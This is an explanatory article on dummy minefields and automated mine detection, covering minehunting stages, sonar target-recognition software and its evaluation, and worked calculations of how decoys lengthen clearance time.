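# Dummy minefields and automated mine detection at sea

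## Sea mines, minehunting and dummy mines

A dummy minefield consists of harmless objects laid on the seabed to pass for sea mines, with or without live mines among them. Clearance teams must treat each object as a possible mine until it has been inspected closely, which is slow. Over the past two decades, navies have moved much of this work from crewed ships to uncrewed vehicles and automated part of the sonar image analysis. Dummies therefore take up vehicle time as well as human attention, and they can also cause the software to make mistakes.

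Sea mining has long favoured the side that lays the mines. In *Oceanography and Mine Warfare* (2000), the US National Research Council counted more than 50 countries that could lay mines and more than 300 types available to them. It judged that the cost of countering a mine is out of all proportion to the mine's size and price. A dummy mine, or decoy, widens that gap because it contains no weapon but still has to be dealt with.

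### Types of mine

Two facts about a mine matter most to the people clearing it: where it sits in the water, and what makes it fire.

A moored mine has a buoyant case, which an anchored cable holds at a set depth. A bottom mine is heavier than water and lies on the seabed. On soft ground it may sink partly or wholly into the sediment, and navies then call it a buried mine. These categories come from *Mine Warfare* (1996), a U.S. Navy and Marine Corps manual for commanders at sea, which also covers drifting mines that float free with wind and current.

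Dummies cause the most confusion where the live mines are bottom mines, because these lie among rocks, wreckage and rubbish, some of it about the same size. Moored mines hang in open water, where there are few other objects. Burial makes the problem harder, because sediment hides a mine's shape from sonar and cameras. In very shallow water, according to the inshore chapter of the National Research Council's *Naval Mine Warfare* (2001), trained sea mammals were then the only means in service for finding buried mines. These waters also had the most mine-like rubbish on the bottom, because pleasure boats, fishing vessels and merchant ships use them most heavily.

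A contact mine fires when a ship strikes it. An influence mine fires without contact, when its sensors detect the change a passing ship makes in the magnetic field, the sound in the water or the water pressure beneath the hull. Some influence mines require a combination of these changes. A dummy has no firing mechanism, which is why it affects the two main methods of clearance so differently.

### Minesweeping and minehunting

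Minesweeping clears water without finding each mine. In mechanical sweeping, ships or helicopters tow a cable that cuts the moorings of moored mines. The mines then float to the surface, where divers destroy them. *Naval Mine Warfare*, published online by the US Navy's history office, describes one arrangement in which two ships drag the cable between them at a safe distance apart. In influence sweeping, the towed gear triggers the mines' sensors by giving off signals like those of a real ship, and the mines fire at the gear.

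How long a sweep takes depends on the area, the width of the path and the speed of the tow. The offshore chapter of the National Research Council's *Naval Mine Warfare* (2001) described a mechanical sweep that cleared a path 250 yards wide at about 8 knots. That is roughly one square nautical mile an hour, before allowing for turns and overlaps. Harmless objects on the seabed would not change this rate.

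Minehunters search with sonar or other sensors, investigate each object that resembles a mine, and dispose of the mines one by one. Every extra object that looks like a mine adds work, whether or not it can explode.

A force facing decoys often can't simply sweep instead of hunting. US joint doctrine, in *JP 3-15* (2016), rates hunting as less risky for the clearing force, more thorough and more likely to detect mines than sweeping. Sweeping gear also has to suit the mine, because the signals that set off one type may not set off another. The National Research Council warned in 2001 that pressure mines do not respond to magnetic or acoustic sweeping at all, so navies have to hunt them.

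An influence sweep also cannot be used to distinguish a field that holds only dummies from one with live mines that the gear failed to trigger, since nothing explodes in either case. *JP 3-15* accordingly lists checking whether mines are present as one of the purposes of hunting.

The National Research Council expected hunting to be very slow where the seabed holds too many mine-like objects and ships have no alternative route, and thought that sweeping might become necessary. A crowded seabed can therefore lead a commander to choose sweeping to save time, even when hunting is better suited to the mines.

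### The minehunting chain

Minehunting has four steps, and the terms for what passes between them are worth keeping apart.

The first step in minehunting is detection, in which a sonar sends out sound and records the echoes. A side-scan sonar builds an image of the seabed from echoes on either side of a moving vehicle, and a synthetic aperture sonar combines successive echoes for finer detail at long range. Any object that the sonar or its software flags for further attention is called a contact.

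The vehicle or ship normally covers the area in parallel tracks, and planners have to decide how far apart to space them. In the US procedure that the National Research Council described in 2000, planners used the type of seabed to look up the width over which the sonar would detect mines and the probability of detection within that width. From these they worked out how many tracks would make the area acceptably safe. The Council criticised the procedure for treating the width as fixed when it varies with the properties of the water. If the true width is smaller than assumed, strips of seabed go unsearched (navies call them "holidays"). If it is larger, the searchers waste time covering some of the seabed twice.

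The next step is classification, in which a person or a program judges from the sonar data whether the contact could be a mine. If so, it is classed as a mine-like object and stays on the list. If not, it is removed, and normally nobody looks at it again. Removing a mine from the list is a much worse mistake than keeping a harmless object, which only leads to an inspection. A mine removed by mistake stays in the channel and adds to the residual risk, which is the chance that a ship sets off a mine that clearance has missed.

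Identification is the close inspection, usually by camera or diver, that determines whether an object is a mine. Murky water shortens the distance at which a camera is useful, and currents can hamper both divers and vehicles.

The last step is neutralisation, which means destroying, removing or disabling the identified mine.

In 2001 the US Navy split these steps between different equipment. On its minehunting ships, one sonar handled detection and classification. A tethered underwater vehicle then went out to the mine-like object, found it again with its own sonar, examined it with a low-light television camera and floodlights, and placed an explosive charge beside it if it was a mine. The Navy's minehunting helicopters searched much faster, but according to the National Research Council they could only detect and classify objects. A ship or a team of divers had to follow up every mine-like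 object the helicopters reported, including any dummies. They also could not send data beyond the horizon, so most of the analysis had to wait until the helicopters returned.

Uncrewed vehicles have since come into use at every stage of minehunting. In 2025 the US Navy decommissioned half of its Avenger-class mine countermeasures ships and began replacing them with littoral combat ships, small warships that carry uncrewed surface and underwater vehicles, sonars and crewed helicopters (Military Times, *The US Navy decommissioned Middle East minesweepers last year*, 2026). Together, these systems are meant to detect, identify and neutralise mines, but the Pentagon's test office had too little data to judge whether they did so effectively (Michigan Public, 2026). Britain has also been moving towards uncrewed systems, and the Royal Navy has put a new underwater mine-disposal system aboard the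 support ship RFA Lyme Bay (Schuler, *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape*, 2026).

Machines have taken over more of the physical work than of the decisions. The tethered vehicle of 2001 already carried no crew, but people on the ship controlled it through a cable and identified objects from its camera images. Recognition software now helps sift contacts. Commanders still decide how much risk an operation may leave behind, and *JP 3-15* requires the mission statement to specify it. Navy divers still worked alongside underwater drones in the 2026 clearance of the Strait of Hormuz, according to Stephen N R (2026) in *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz*.

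### Dummy mines and clutter

The U.S. Navy and Marine Corps manual defines dummy mines as mine-like objects or sonar decoys that the enemy places in a minefield to complicate hunting. It adds that anything that produces a mine-like image on the sonar display could count as one. The clearer must then classify each object or mark it and keep ships away from it. Marking takes much less effort where ships have room to go around, but a narrow strait or harbour approach may not have that room.

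Clutter means rocks, wreckage, rubbish and other objects that look like mines but that nobody laid to deceive. American documents call these "non-mine, mine-like bottom objects", or NOMBOs. A dummy differs from clutter in that someone laid it to deceive, but that intention can't be read directly from a sonar echo. Both first appear as contacts, and if the sonar operator or the software reports either as mine-like, that report is a false alarm.

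Because the manual defines a dummy as whatever produces a mine-like image, whether an object works as a dummy depends partly on the sonar used. The National Research Council made the equivalent point about clutter in 2001, noting that the density of mine-like objects in the same area can vary a good deal with a sonar's resolution and signal processing. A count of mine-like objects therefore depends on both the seabed and the equipment, and counts from two different systems aren't directly comparable.

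US planners nevertheless need a number, and the National Research Council set out the scale they used in 2000.

| Clutter class | Mine-like objects per square nautical mile |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 14 |
| 2 | 15 to 40 |
| 3 | more than 40 |

The planners combined this class with a letter for the type of bottom, from A for the best hunting ground to D for a seabed in which mines were likely to become buried, so every area was rated between A1 and D3. In the highest class, a channel one nautical mile wide and ten long would contain more than 400 mine-like objects before anyone had laid a mine in it. According to the Council, the density of these objects affects the time a mission needs and the number of objects that the hunters identify wrongly.

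Such an estimate comes from earlier surveys, and the Council noted that remote regions often had none. The estimate doesn't include dummies laid after the survey, so a plan based on it will allow too little time.

Surveys can help minehunters tell old clutter from newly laid objects. The National Research Council described an idea, then still in development, called change detection. Surveyors map the objects on the seabed in peacetime, and if mining is later suspected, minehunters can quickly discount everything already on the map. This should work well against old clutter, but it cannot rule out a dummy laid since the last survey, because the dummy is as new as any live mine. Narrowing the search to recent arrivals is still a great help if most of the objects are old. In 2001 the Council expected the US survey database to remain sparse for a long time, for lack of survey ships and money.

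The National Research Council discussed dummies only briefly in 2000, in a passage on offensive mining. It wrote that they "can greatly complicate" clearance, because the clearer must hunt and classify them to make sure they are not live. It gave no measurement of the delay, and its history of mine warfare from 1776 to the Gulf War of 1991 includes no case of a dummy minefield.

The closest example is a delay caused by live mines at Wonsan, Korea, in 1950. About 3,000 contact and magnetic mines kept a fleet of 250 ships waiting offshore for more than a week while ten American minesweepers tried to open a channel. This is good evidence that a few clearance vessels can determine how fast a very large force advances, but weak evidence about dummies, because the mines were real and the ships clearing them were sweeping, the method dummies affect least.

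### Laid decoys, existing clutter and announced minefields

Laying dummies is one way to make an opponent search for mines that are not there. The same passage in the Council's report mentions two others. On a rough, cluttered seabed, an effective minefield needs only a few live mines, because the objects already there can be mistaken for mines. The threat of mining alone can also tie up an opponent's forces as a real minefield would. The U.S. Navy and U.S. Marine Corps likewise said in 1996 that mining may be very effective when it is "only simulated or threatened", and that ships must avoid an area declared mined as if it were land.

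David Bushnell devised the first sea mines in 1776. They were gunpowder kegs and not very reliable, but the Council credited them with deterring British naval operations in harbours and rivers. In 2026 Iran claimed to have mined a broad area around the Strait of Hormuz (Wills, 2026, *A Brief History of U.S. Naval Mine Warfare in the Persian Gulf*). In March that year, however, the US defense secretary said there was "no clear evidence" of mines there (Defense News, 2026, *The US has several options to counter Iranian mines*).

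These three situations create different work for the clearer. If a minefield has only been announced, the hunters still have to search the area, but they will have little to inspect on a clean seabed. Clutter adds inspections, though a good peacetime survey can eliminate many of them in advance. Laid decoys add inspections that no earlier survey can eliminate. The clearer won't know at the start which situation applies, and more than one may apply at once, because an announced field may lie on a cluttered bottom and contain both decoys and a few live mines.

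*JP 3-15* provides for this uncertainty with an "exploratory operation", which aims only to find out whether mines are present. Finding one live mine answers the question, but finding none is harder to interpret, because the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to detect a mine if one was there. Clutter and decoys both reduce that likelihood.

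## How software finds mine-like objects in sonar images

The chance that a search will find a mine depends on the sonar, the seabed and, increasingly, the software that analyses the images. This software, known as automatic target recognition, finds and classifies mine-like objects in sensor data. A common design works in stages and can miss a mine at any of them. One program picks out patches of an image for closer analysis, another gives each patch a score, and the software reports every patch that scores above a set threshold.

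### From echo to image

To image the seabed, an underwater vehicle travels in a straight line and sends pulses of sound out to both sides. The delay before an echo returns gives the distance to whatever reflected it, and the strength of the echo sets the shade of a point in the image. Each pulse produces one line of points, and the lines are stacked in order to form a picture of the seabed. Steiniger, Groen and colleagues (2021) call this picture a waterfall image in *A study on modern deep learning detection algorithms for automatic target recognition*.

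A hard object standing up from the seabed leaves two marks in the sonar image. It returns a strong echo, called the highlight. It also stops sound from reaching the seabed behind it, as DOSITS's *How is sound used to find objects on the ocean bottom?* explains, and the strip without an echo is called its acoustic shadow. Many displays show the highlight bright and the shadow dark, but *Side-Scan Sonar*, a guide from the US ocean agency NOAA, describes the opposite convention.

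The shadow gives the object's height. If the sonar is 10 metres above the seabed and a 2-metre shadow ends 40 metres away horizontally, then by similar triangles the object is half a metre tall. Both marks change with the direction of view, so one object can look quite different on two passes. *Learning Which Side to Scan* (2024), a study of how to plan repeat passes, describes side-scan images as highly dependent on viewing angle and target geometry.

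Side-scan images also lose detail with distance. A longer row of sensors would help, but a small vehicle can't carry one. Synthetic aperture sonar instead images each spot with several overlapping pulses. Hansen, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, describes how this lets a short array moving along a known track act as a long one. NOAA's *Synthetic Aperture Sonar (SAS)* puts the resolution at up to 30 times that of side-scan, but the equipment costs more to run, generally covers less ground and has to keep to a predetermined path.

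### From image to score

A survey produces more imagery than people can easily inspect, and most of it shows empty seabed, so a candidate detector scans it first. *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (Moore, Hurt and Malof, 2026) tests a system whose detector finds places that reflect a lot of sound energy and cuts out a small patch around each one. The detector does not distinguish mines from boulders. If it misses a mine, later stages cannot recover it, and a test that uses only the selected patches will not count the miss.

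The software then resizes the patch to a standard number of pixels and stretches its brightness to a standard range. A neural network, which is a mathematical function f with a very large number of adjustable parameters θ, takes the patch x and computes a score s = f(x; θ). During training, a program feeds the network patches that people have already labelled as target or non-target, measures how far each score is from the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Non-targets vastly outnumber targets, so Moore and colleagues used an error measure that gives less weight to patches the network already gets right.

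Finally, the software compares the score, s, with the detection threshold, t. If s is greater than t, the software adds the object to the operator's list as a mine-like contact. Otherwise, it discards the object. A score of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance of a mine, because the error measure that Moore and colleagues chose tends to produce badly calibrated scores. This is why they did not simply set the threshold at 0.5.

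Some systems merge these stages. Steiniger and colleagues tested three networks that take in a whole section of the waterfall image and return boxes around suspected objects, each with a score. In one test image that contained no target, all three networks marked two small mounds as targets because the mounds had a highlight and a shadow like those of the training targets.

### On board or after the mission

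For years, analysts ran such software after the vehicle had come back. Aubard, Madureira and colleagues (2024), in *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics*, point out that the vehicle then cannot react to anything it passes. If a contact looks doubtful, someone has to send a vehicle out again. Software on board can change the route during the survey so that the vehicle takes another look while it is still nearby.

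The main constraint on board a vehicle is computing power. The most accurate network in the Steiniger study processed 31 images a second on a high-end graphics processor, but took about five seconds per image on an ordinary workstation processor. Either would keep up with the sonar, which would take a minute to collect the data for one image. But a vehicle carries a smaller, slower computer, and the study did not test one. Computing power does not limit analysis ashore, where the analyst can also compare all the passes over a spot before deciding.

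Crews can also divide the work between software and people. The survey firm Bedrock announced in a press release, published in Seapower Magazine as *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (2026), that its fleet of underwater vehicles now detects and classifies seabed contacts on board while people review them in real time. This removes much of the delay, provided the vehicle can send its contacts to the reviewers.

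### Detection probability and false alarms

Detection probability is the share of the mines present that the software reports, and measuring it requires a rule for what counts as a hit. Steiniger and colleagues tested their networks on a lake that was not in the training data and held 55 labelled objects. The best network found 89.0% of them when the box it drew had to lie within one metre of the true position, and 98.2% when the limit was two metres.

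The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that the software reports as mine-like. Researchers who scan whole images often can't calculate it, because nobody can say how many harmless objects an image contains. They count false alarms per image or per unit of area instead. If the seabed had twice as many rocks, the software would report the same share of them but raise twice as many false alarms per square mile.

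Lowering the threshold raises both detection probability and false alarms. Plotting detection probability against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve shows the available trade-offs, but someone still has to choose a threshold. A good classifier's curve rises steeply because the classifier finds most mines before it reports much clutter. The area under the curve summarizes performance in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen mine scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless object. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing.

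A crew with a list of contacts most needs to know what share of them are mines, which neither axis of the curve shows. Machine-learning researchers call this share precision, and they call detection probability recall. Two common scores combine them. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R) at one threshold, 2PR/(P + R). Average precision is the mean precision over all levels of recall, so it does not depend on a particular threshold.

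### Two evaluations from 2026

Moore, Hurt and Malof worked with 500,000 synthetic aperture sonar patches from three places with different seabeds and water conditions. They trained each network on data from two of the places and tested it on the third, then rotated. This is a much harder test than mixing all the patches and holding some back, and closer to what happens when a vehicle goes somewhere new. They compared 14 versions of six network designs with two smaller networks from earlier sonar research, including these:

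| Network | Parameters (millions) | Average precision (%) | Best F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-152 | 58 | 89.5 | 90.0 |
| Swin-Base | 87 | 84.7 | 92.2 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 88 | 84.4 | 91.2 |
| ViT-Large | 303 | 67.1 | 80.8 |
| ResNet18 (earlier research) | 11 | 57.0 | 69.9 |
| TinyCNN (earlier research) | under 1 | 55.4 | 71.0 |

Sonar researchers had favoured small networks because they thought large ones would memorise scarce data. These results are strong evidence against that view, but the largest network was far from the best, so design matters as well as size.

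The absolute figures need more caution than the ranking. The F1 column uses the threshold that worked best on the test data, which a crew in a new area would not know in advance. The researchers also chose training settings by the settings' average score across the same three places, which probably inflates the results somewhat.

Precision also depends on how much clutter is in the test. Moore and colleagues adjusted their data to about 30 clutter patches for every 7 targets. Software that reports 95% of targets and 5% of clutter would have a precision of 82% there. The set they used to monitor training had 159 non-targets for each target, and the same software would have a precision of only 11% on it. A precision figure therefore doesn't apply to a seabed with a different mixture of targets and clutter.

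*Mine-JEPA* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used a public collection of 1,170 side-scan sonar images in which people had marked 437 "mine-like contacts" and 231 "non-mine bottom objects", or clutter. The researchers first trained a network without labels on about 153,000 patches of these images, teaching it to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same patch. They then used the labelled patches to train it to separate mine-like contacts from everything else. The network reached an F1 score of 0.935 and found about 91% of the mine-like contacts. A general-purpose image network that others had trained on 1.7 billion pictures found 88%.

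That comparison used only 86 test patches. If about half were mine-like, a single extra miss would lower the detection figure by more than two percentage points, so the gap between the networks amounts to one or two objects. All the images also came from one collection, so the result is weak evidence of how the networks would perform on other seabeds or with other sonars. When Kwon and colleagues used three classes instead of two, bottom clutter was the hardest to classify, with an F1 score of 0.734. More encouragingly, a version with a quarter of the parameters did about as well, which would suit a vehicle's small computer.

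### Scarce training images and unfamiliar seabeds

Every survey produces images of empty seabed, but images of mines are scarce because somebody has to put a suitable object on the bottom, record where it is and survey it from many directions. Moore, Vetaw and Malof (2026), in *A Comparison of Data Augmentation Methods for Training Deep Neural Networks*, had 1,660 target images and 35,661 of clutter. One of the three works at the US Navy's mine warfare laboratory in Panama City, Florida, so the shortage evidently affects Navy researchers too.

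With few examples, a network can learn to rely on features that happen to appear alongside the targets. If most of the mine images came from one sandy test range, relying on the texture of that sand would improve the network's results in training but cause errors elsewhere. In the three-site study, every network learned to classify its training patches almost perfectly. The large differences in the table appeared only when Moore and colleagues tested the networks at a site not used in training.

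Researchers can make up for having few images in several ways. One is to start with a network that has already learned edges and textures from ordinary photographs. In the three-site study, this raised Swin-Base's average precision from 52% to 76%, and photographs were a better starting point than radar or ultrasound images. Another way is to train on altered copies of the target images. Moore and colleagues raised one network's average precision from 74.8% to 86.3% by enlarging, shrinking, rotating and combining images and changing their contrast. The same changes did not improve a second network. Moore and colleagues split their data at random, so the training and test sets may have contained the same seabeds, and the gain on a new seabed could be smaller.

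Simulation could in principle supply any number of targets. In *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers*, Blanford and Williams tested how realistic simulated images were by recording spheres and rough surfaces with an in-air laboratory sonar and simulating the same scenes. They then trained 14 small networks to tell the real images from the simulated ones. The networks did this very well or perfectly on images of a sphere alone, but most did worse once the researchers added the same measured background to both kinds of image. Simulated targets may therefore be more usable in complicated scenes than in simple ones, but the networks could still exploit differences that have nothing to do with mines.

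Even with plenty of target images, the software can perform poorly on a new seabed. In *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing*, Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues (2024) drew on the operational experience of SeeByte, a Scottish company that makes such software. They report that accuracy falls quickly on complex seabeds, where strong patterns both create false detections and hide real objects. Their remedy is to estimate the loss of accuracy during the mission. The vehicle's software inserts simulated objects at random places in the image it has just recorded, runs the recognition program and counts how many it finds. Repeating this produces a map of estimated detection probability, and the vehicle can go back over the areas where that probability is lowest before it leaves. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the simulated objects resemble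 real ones, but it applies to the seabed being surveyed, unlike a score from another sea.

Software can also score well on single images while describing the same patch of seabed inconsistently from one pass to the next. In *How reliable is an embedding of the seabed?*, Horsley, Pizarro and colleagues (2026) took pairs of synthetic aperture images of the same patches from overlapping passes, and compared how a network trained on photographs represented each pair internally. A simple classifier using those representations recognised coral well, with an area under the curve of 0.93. Yet the representations agreed poorly between passes, scoring 0.20 on a reliability scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The study concerned coral, not mines, but mine-recognition software has to cope with the same changes of view.

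Changing the sonar or the type of mine causes similar trouble. Aubard and colleagues warn that images from different brands of sonar differ enough to cause a network to make errors. The US Navy used to need up to six months to update its models to recognise new mines, according to *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026). The survey *Sonar Image Datasets* (2025) notes that the field lacks standard tests and comprehensive public data, so outsiders cannot easily check how well any system handles such changes.

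### Why decoys are different from clutter

Sharper images, more training examples and better networks help software tell mines from clutter such as rocks, because the two usually differ in some way that the sonar records.

A decoy's maker tries to remove the differences between it and a real mine. If the decoy returns a highlight and a shadow like a mine's, a high score is correct as a judgement of shape. The mistake comes afterwards, in concluding from the shape that the object is a mine. A decoy therefore doesn't have to exploit a flaw in the network, unlike an adversarial example, which someone has deliberately made or altered so that a trained model gets it wrong.

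The score depends only on the patch x. If mines and decoys produce the same patches equally often, any network will give them the same distribution of scores, and the software will report the same share of each at every threshold. The ROC curve for mines against decoys is then a straight diagonal with an area of 0.5 under it, and no amount of training on such patches can improve it. A better shape classifier may even report good decoys more reliably. The collection that Kwon and colleagues used has the label "mine-like contact", which would also be correct for a convincing decoy.

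In practice, decoys may not match real mines perfectly. If software can tell a crude decoy from a mine, the decoy is just more clutter to the mine-clearance crew. The trouble decoys cause depends largely on the share of them that the software reports as mine-like.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An area holds 10 mines and 490 pieces of clutter, and the software reports 95% of mines and 5% of clutter. On average it will report 9.5 mines and 24.5 pieces of clutter, or 34 contacts in all. The chance that any one of them is a mine follows from Bayes' rule, which combines how common mines are among the objects with how often the software reports each kind:

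P(mine | reported) = P(reported | mine) × P(mine) / P(reported)

Mines make up 10 of the 500 objects, or 2%, and clutter makes up the other 98%. The software classifies 95% of each kind correctly, so the mines it reports are 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 of all objects, and the clutter it mistakes for mines is 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049. Together these contacts are 0.068 of all objects, and 0.019 / 0.068 = 0.28, so about 28% of the contacts are mines. The list is mostly clutter, despite the software's accuracy, because clutter is so much more common than mines.

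Now someone adds 200 decoys, and the software reports 90% of them.

| Object | Number in the area | Share reported | Average number of contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Clutter | 490 | 5% | 24.5 |
| Decoy | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| Total | 700 | | 214 |

Mines are now 10/700 of the objects, clutter 490/700 and decoys 200/700. Bayes' rule gives

P(mine | reported) = (0.95 × 10/700) / (0.95 × 10/700 + 0.05 × 490/700 + 0.90 × 200/700) = 0.044

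Only 4.4% of the contacts are mines, or about one in 23, and the crew has more than six times as many to inspect.

A mine is 19 times as likely as a piece of clutter to trigger a report (0.95/0.05), so a report is strong evidence that the object isn't clutter. But a mine is only 1.06 times as likely as a decoy to trigger one (0.95/0.90), so the number of decoys per mine falls from 20 before the search to about 19 among the contacts.

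If engineers improved the software so that it never reported clutter, every contact would be a mine in a field without decoys. With decoys, the list would shrink only from 214 contacts to about 190, and the share of mines would rise from 4.4% to 5%. If the software instead rejected decoys as well as it now rejects clutter, reporting 5% of each, the list would shrink to 44 contacts, of which 22% would be mines.

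Laying the decoys changed neither the software's detection probability nor its false-alarm rate for clutter, so a test that used only mines and clutter would produce the same scores as before.

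## How false targets use up clearance time

In the invented example, 200 decoys lengthened the list of contacts from 34 to 214 without adding any mines. The extra contacts take the crew hours to work through, and a short formula breaks down that time.

### Survey time and inspection time

Clearance time, T, is roughly the time spent searching the seabed plus the time spent looking closely at what the search turned up:

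T = A/(w·v) + c·t/k

The area to search is A. A single vehicle surveys it at speed v, and its sonar covers a strip of seabed of width w (the swath width) on each track, so it covers an area of w·v in an hour. There are c contacts to inspect, each inspection takes a time t, and k vehicles inspect in parallel. The formula leaves out neutralisation, which depends on the number of mines, not decoys, provided the crew identifies each object first.

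If each inspection takes 30 minutes and the crew has one vehicle, 34 contacts take 17 hours and 214 take 107. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the survey vehicle covers an area of 10 square nautical miles at 4 knots, with a swath 0.1 nautical miles wide. The survey then takes 25 hours with or without decoys, so the decoys lengthen the whole operation from 42 hours to 132. Each decoy adds 27 minutes on average, because the software reports 90% of them and each report takes 30 minutes to inspect.

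| Improvement | Hours without decoys | Hours with 200 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 + 17 = 42 | 25 + 107 = 132 |
| Survey twice as fast | 12.5 + 17 = 29.5 | 12.5 + 107 = 119.5 |
| Inspections in 15 minutes | 25 + 8.5 = 33.5 | 25 + 53.5 = 78.5 |
| Four inspection vehicles | 25 + 4.25 ≈ 29 | 25 + 26.75 ≈ 52 |

A wider swath, a higher speed or a second survey vehicle reduces only the survey time, A/(w·v). This saves 30% of the total time when there are no decoys but only 9% when there are. Faster inspections and extra inspection vehicles reduce only the inspection time, c·t/k, so they save much more time in a field full of decoys. Still, four inspection vehicles working among decoys take longer than one working without them.

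Half an hour per inspection is a plausible figure. *System for in-stride identification of minelike contacts for surface countermeasures* (Richardson, 2004), a US Navy patent for an uncrewed inspection vehicle, gives an average of 15 to 30 minutes to identify and neutralise a mine-like contact, not always including the time needed to find it again. Sam Richardson was arguing for a faster system and describing the crewed ships of the time, so the figures may be too high.

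On those ships, an object took up time even if the operator rejected it. Richardson gave 5 to 15 minutes per contact for classification alone, because the ship had to slow down and manoeuvre while the operator decided. At 10 minutes each, the 500 objects in the original example would have taken 83 hours to classify. An object that recognition software correctly rejects now takes almost no time, but a decoy that the software reports still needs a full inspection.

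### Where the formula is too optimistic

A/(w·v) is the time for a perfect survey, with no gaps or overlaps between tracks and a sonar that detects everything in its swath. Henry Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, a review of the field, gives a formula for the opposite case, in which the searcher scatters effort over the area at random. The chance of detecting an object after a time T is then

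P = 1 − exp(−RT/A)

where R is the sweep rate, the area searched per hour. With R equal to w·v, the 25 hours that would complete a perfect survey give only a 63% chance of detection, and reaching 95% takes about 75 hours. A vehicle following planned tracks should do much better than random, but currents, navigation errors and patchy sonar coverage all push the survey towards the slower figure. If the planners want a second pass over every track, the survey time simply doubles.

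Recharging and travel also add to the inspection time. Suppose the inspection vehicle can work for 6 hours and then needs 3 hours for recovery, recharging and relaunch. Without decoys, the 17 hours of inspections take three trips with two breaks between them, or 23 hours. With decoys, the 107 hours of inspections take 18 trips with 17 breaks, or 158 hours. The breaks increase the delay caused by the decoys from 90 hours to 135.

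MarineLink's *Getting to the Bottom of the Navies' Mine Warfare Challenges* explains why these breaks are hard to avoid. Most vehicles have to return to the host ship so that the crew can remove the data storage and connect it to a computer. Some have pressurised hulls, which the crew must depressurise before reaching the batteries. Engineers have built prototype underwater docks that would recharge a vehicle and collect its data, but someone has to put the dock in place, and corrosion and marine growth can damage it.

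In *Evaluating the combined UUV efforts in a large-scale mine warfare environment*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Thompson (2015) estimated that one vehicle would need 6.5 hours to inspect 15 mines, or 26 minutes per contact. The inspections take up to 10 minutes each, or 2.5 hours in total. The rest is overhead from the return leg, the boat trips to and from the ship, and the analysts' review of the data. The estimate looks low, because it allows 2.75 hours for the inspections and return leg together, which would take about 3.5 hours at the thesis's stated rates.

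The inspection vehicles can't start until the survey vehicle comes back, unless it can surface or reach a buoy to report its contacts.

Extra vehicles also help only if there are enough people to run them. Sam Richardson proposed sending several vehicles from one ship to inspect different contacts at once, each with its own operator and console. With eight vehicles and three operators, the crew could still inspect only three contacts at once (k = 3). Greater autonomy eases this limit but does not remove it. If one specialist has to spend 10 minutes on the images of each contact, 214 contacts take about 36 hours, however many vehicles are in the water.

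The inspection time t can fall when contacts lie close together. The usual way to inspect a contact by sonar is to cross it repeatedly in a star pattern, and neighbouring stars overlap. Thompson cites simulations by Bays (2014) in which, for densely packed clusters, a route planned to view several contacts on the same leg was 29% shorter than separate stars. Multiplying the number of contacts by a fixed inspection time would therefore overstate the delay in such clusters.

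### Inspecting now or searching on

A crew that can inspect contacts during the survey must decide what to do each time one appears. James Dobbie's 1974 report for the US Office of Naval Research, *Search Procedures in the Presence of False Contacts*, says that in any search, the searcher can keep observing the contact without acting on it, stop and investigate, or act as if it were the target. Dobbie noted that investigation may not be feasible in combat. Similarly, a minehunting crew can list the contact for later, inspect it at once, or treat it as a mine and either destroy it or keep ships away.

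In the example, the crew finds mines faster by inspecting a contact than by leaving it and starting on fresh seabed, because the survey that found the contact is already done. Without decoys, a contact has a 28% chance of being a mine and takes half an hour to inspect, so inspections find 0.56 mines an hour. Fresh seabed requires more survey as well as more inspections, and the operation as a whole finds 9.5 mines in 42 hours, or 0.23 an hour. Decoys reduce the two rates to 0.09 and 0.07, so inspecting is still faster. This holds as long as the next stretch of seabed is no more densely mined, the contacts all look alike, and switching between survey and inspection takes no time.

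Search theory has a more general version of this result. The subject began with the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War, and its basic problem is how to divide limited search effort over an area to find one target. Its "false targets" are real, harmless objects that the search sensor can't tell from the target, so the term covers both decoys and reported clutter. Dobbie called a 1971 paper by the mathematicians Lawrence Stone and J. A. Stanshine the first serious attempt at a theory of search among false targets. Stone and Stanshine assumed that the searcher could mark each false target after identifying it and so never have to investigate it twice. At sea this requires accurate navigation, because a decoy recorded in slightly the wrong place can be mistaken for a new contact.

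McCray (2017), in *Optimal Semi-Adaptive Search with False Targets*, another Naval Postgraduate School thesis, summarises the main result of that paper, its 1972 sequel and Stone's 1975 textbook *Theory of Optimal Search*. The best policy is "immediate and conclusive", meaning that the searcher investigates each contact as soon as it appears and continues until it is identified. The proof requires that false targets follow a Poisson distribution, that nobody interrupts an investigation once it has started, and that the real target takes at least as long to identify as a false one. If the real target is quicker to identify, a long investigation is a sign that the object is harmless, and the searcher may do better to break off and search elsewhere. A minehunting crew has less freedom to do that, because the abandoned object remains unidentified in the channel.

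The Poisson condition means, roughly, that false targets are scattered independently, so finding some gives no information about how many are left. Dobbie showed that no other distribution has this property. In general, the best plan depends on how many false targets the searcher has already found and, according to the abstract of Dobbie's earlier paper *Some Search Problems with False Contacts*, possibly on where and when they were found. This dependence makes the calculation much harder.

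The Poisson assumption suits rocks and rubbish better than the decoys in a dummy minefield, because a minelayer lays decoys on purpose and has a limited stock of them. If intelligence showed that exactly 200 had been laid, finding 150 would leave only 50, and the planner could expect a larger share of later contacts to be mines. Without such intelligence, the number already found is much harder to interpret, and Dobbie regarded the Poisson distribution as the natural choice for a searcher with the least information.

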